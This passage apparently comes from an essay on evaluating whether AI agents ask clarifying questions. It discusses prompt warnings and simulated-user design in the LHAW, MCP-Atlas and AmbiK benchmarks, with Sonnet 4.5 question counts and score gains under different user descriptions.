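LHAW's instructions warn agents that an automatic grader will look for exact answers and that the task may lack critical information, and tell them to ask the user for missing details. Pu and colleagues explain that this discourages arbitrary assumptions and makes the agents aware that they can ask, but leaves the decision to them. Without any such instructions, a low rate of asking might only mean that an agent had overlooked the tool for asking questions.

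But ordinary users don't announce that they have left something out, and Pu and colleagues don't report results without the warning, so its effect is unknown. They also tested adding descriptions of the user, with Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas. The gain is the increase in the average share of intermediate checks the agent passed.

| What the agent hears about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
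|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 186 | 23.3 points |
| She is waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| She is very busy, so interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Sonnet asked more than twice as many questions when the user was waiting as when the user was busy. The 80 extra questions for the waiting user added only 2.3 points. The task also affected how often Sonnet asked, with an average of 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical instructions with the waiting user and 0.22 on benign ones with the busy user. Rates of asking are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different prompts.

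A warning can also do harm when the agent has no way to ask. Jiang and colleagues told a planner that the user's words might be vague. On clear instructions, its failure rate rose from 53.1% to 53.2% in one of their tables and to 60.0% in another. On vague instructions, it changed by at most about one percentage point. They suspect that the planner began treating clear instructions as vague.

Every shortened instruction in LHAW lacks something, so an agent that trusts the warning will rarely be wrong. Evaluators could run the same tasks with and without the warning and mix in the original, unshortened instructions. An agent with good judgement should ask about the unclear tasks whether or not it is warned, and carry out most of the originals without asking.

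### Users who always know the answer

The simulated user in LHAW is unusually well informed. It knows every missing detail, including a colour code that few people would know from memory. For the MCP-Atlas tasks, Pu and colleagues told it to say it wasn't sure when a question went beyond the original instruction, because they wanted natural conversation without invented facts. But the details they removed were all in that instruction, so the simulated user can always supply them.

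Real people may not have decided what they want, may misunderstand the question or may take an hour to reply. The gains in LHAW are probably larger than an agent would get with such users. But a real user might also volunteer a detail the agent forgot to ask about, and the agent would then score higher than it does with a simulated user that answers only what it is asked.

Huang and colleagues avoid simulated users because the results would depend on how fully each one answered. Their estimate treats all agents alike but doesn't distinguish good questions from bad ones. LHAW's simulated user makes that distinction possible, because an agent that asks about the wrong detail learns nothing useful. A simulated user is therefore better for comparing how well agents ask, provided that the evaluator publishes the simulated user's instructions and tries more than one version of them.

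One version of the simulated user should be able to say "either is fine". In AmbiK, the stored answer to the question about the honey is always the glass container, and LHAW's simulated user always names the original value. An agent tested only with such users gets no evidence that some choices don't matter. If the user says that any colour will do, the checker has to accept any colour for that run.
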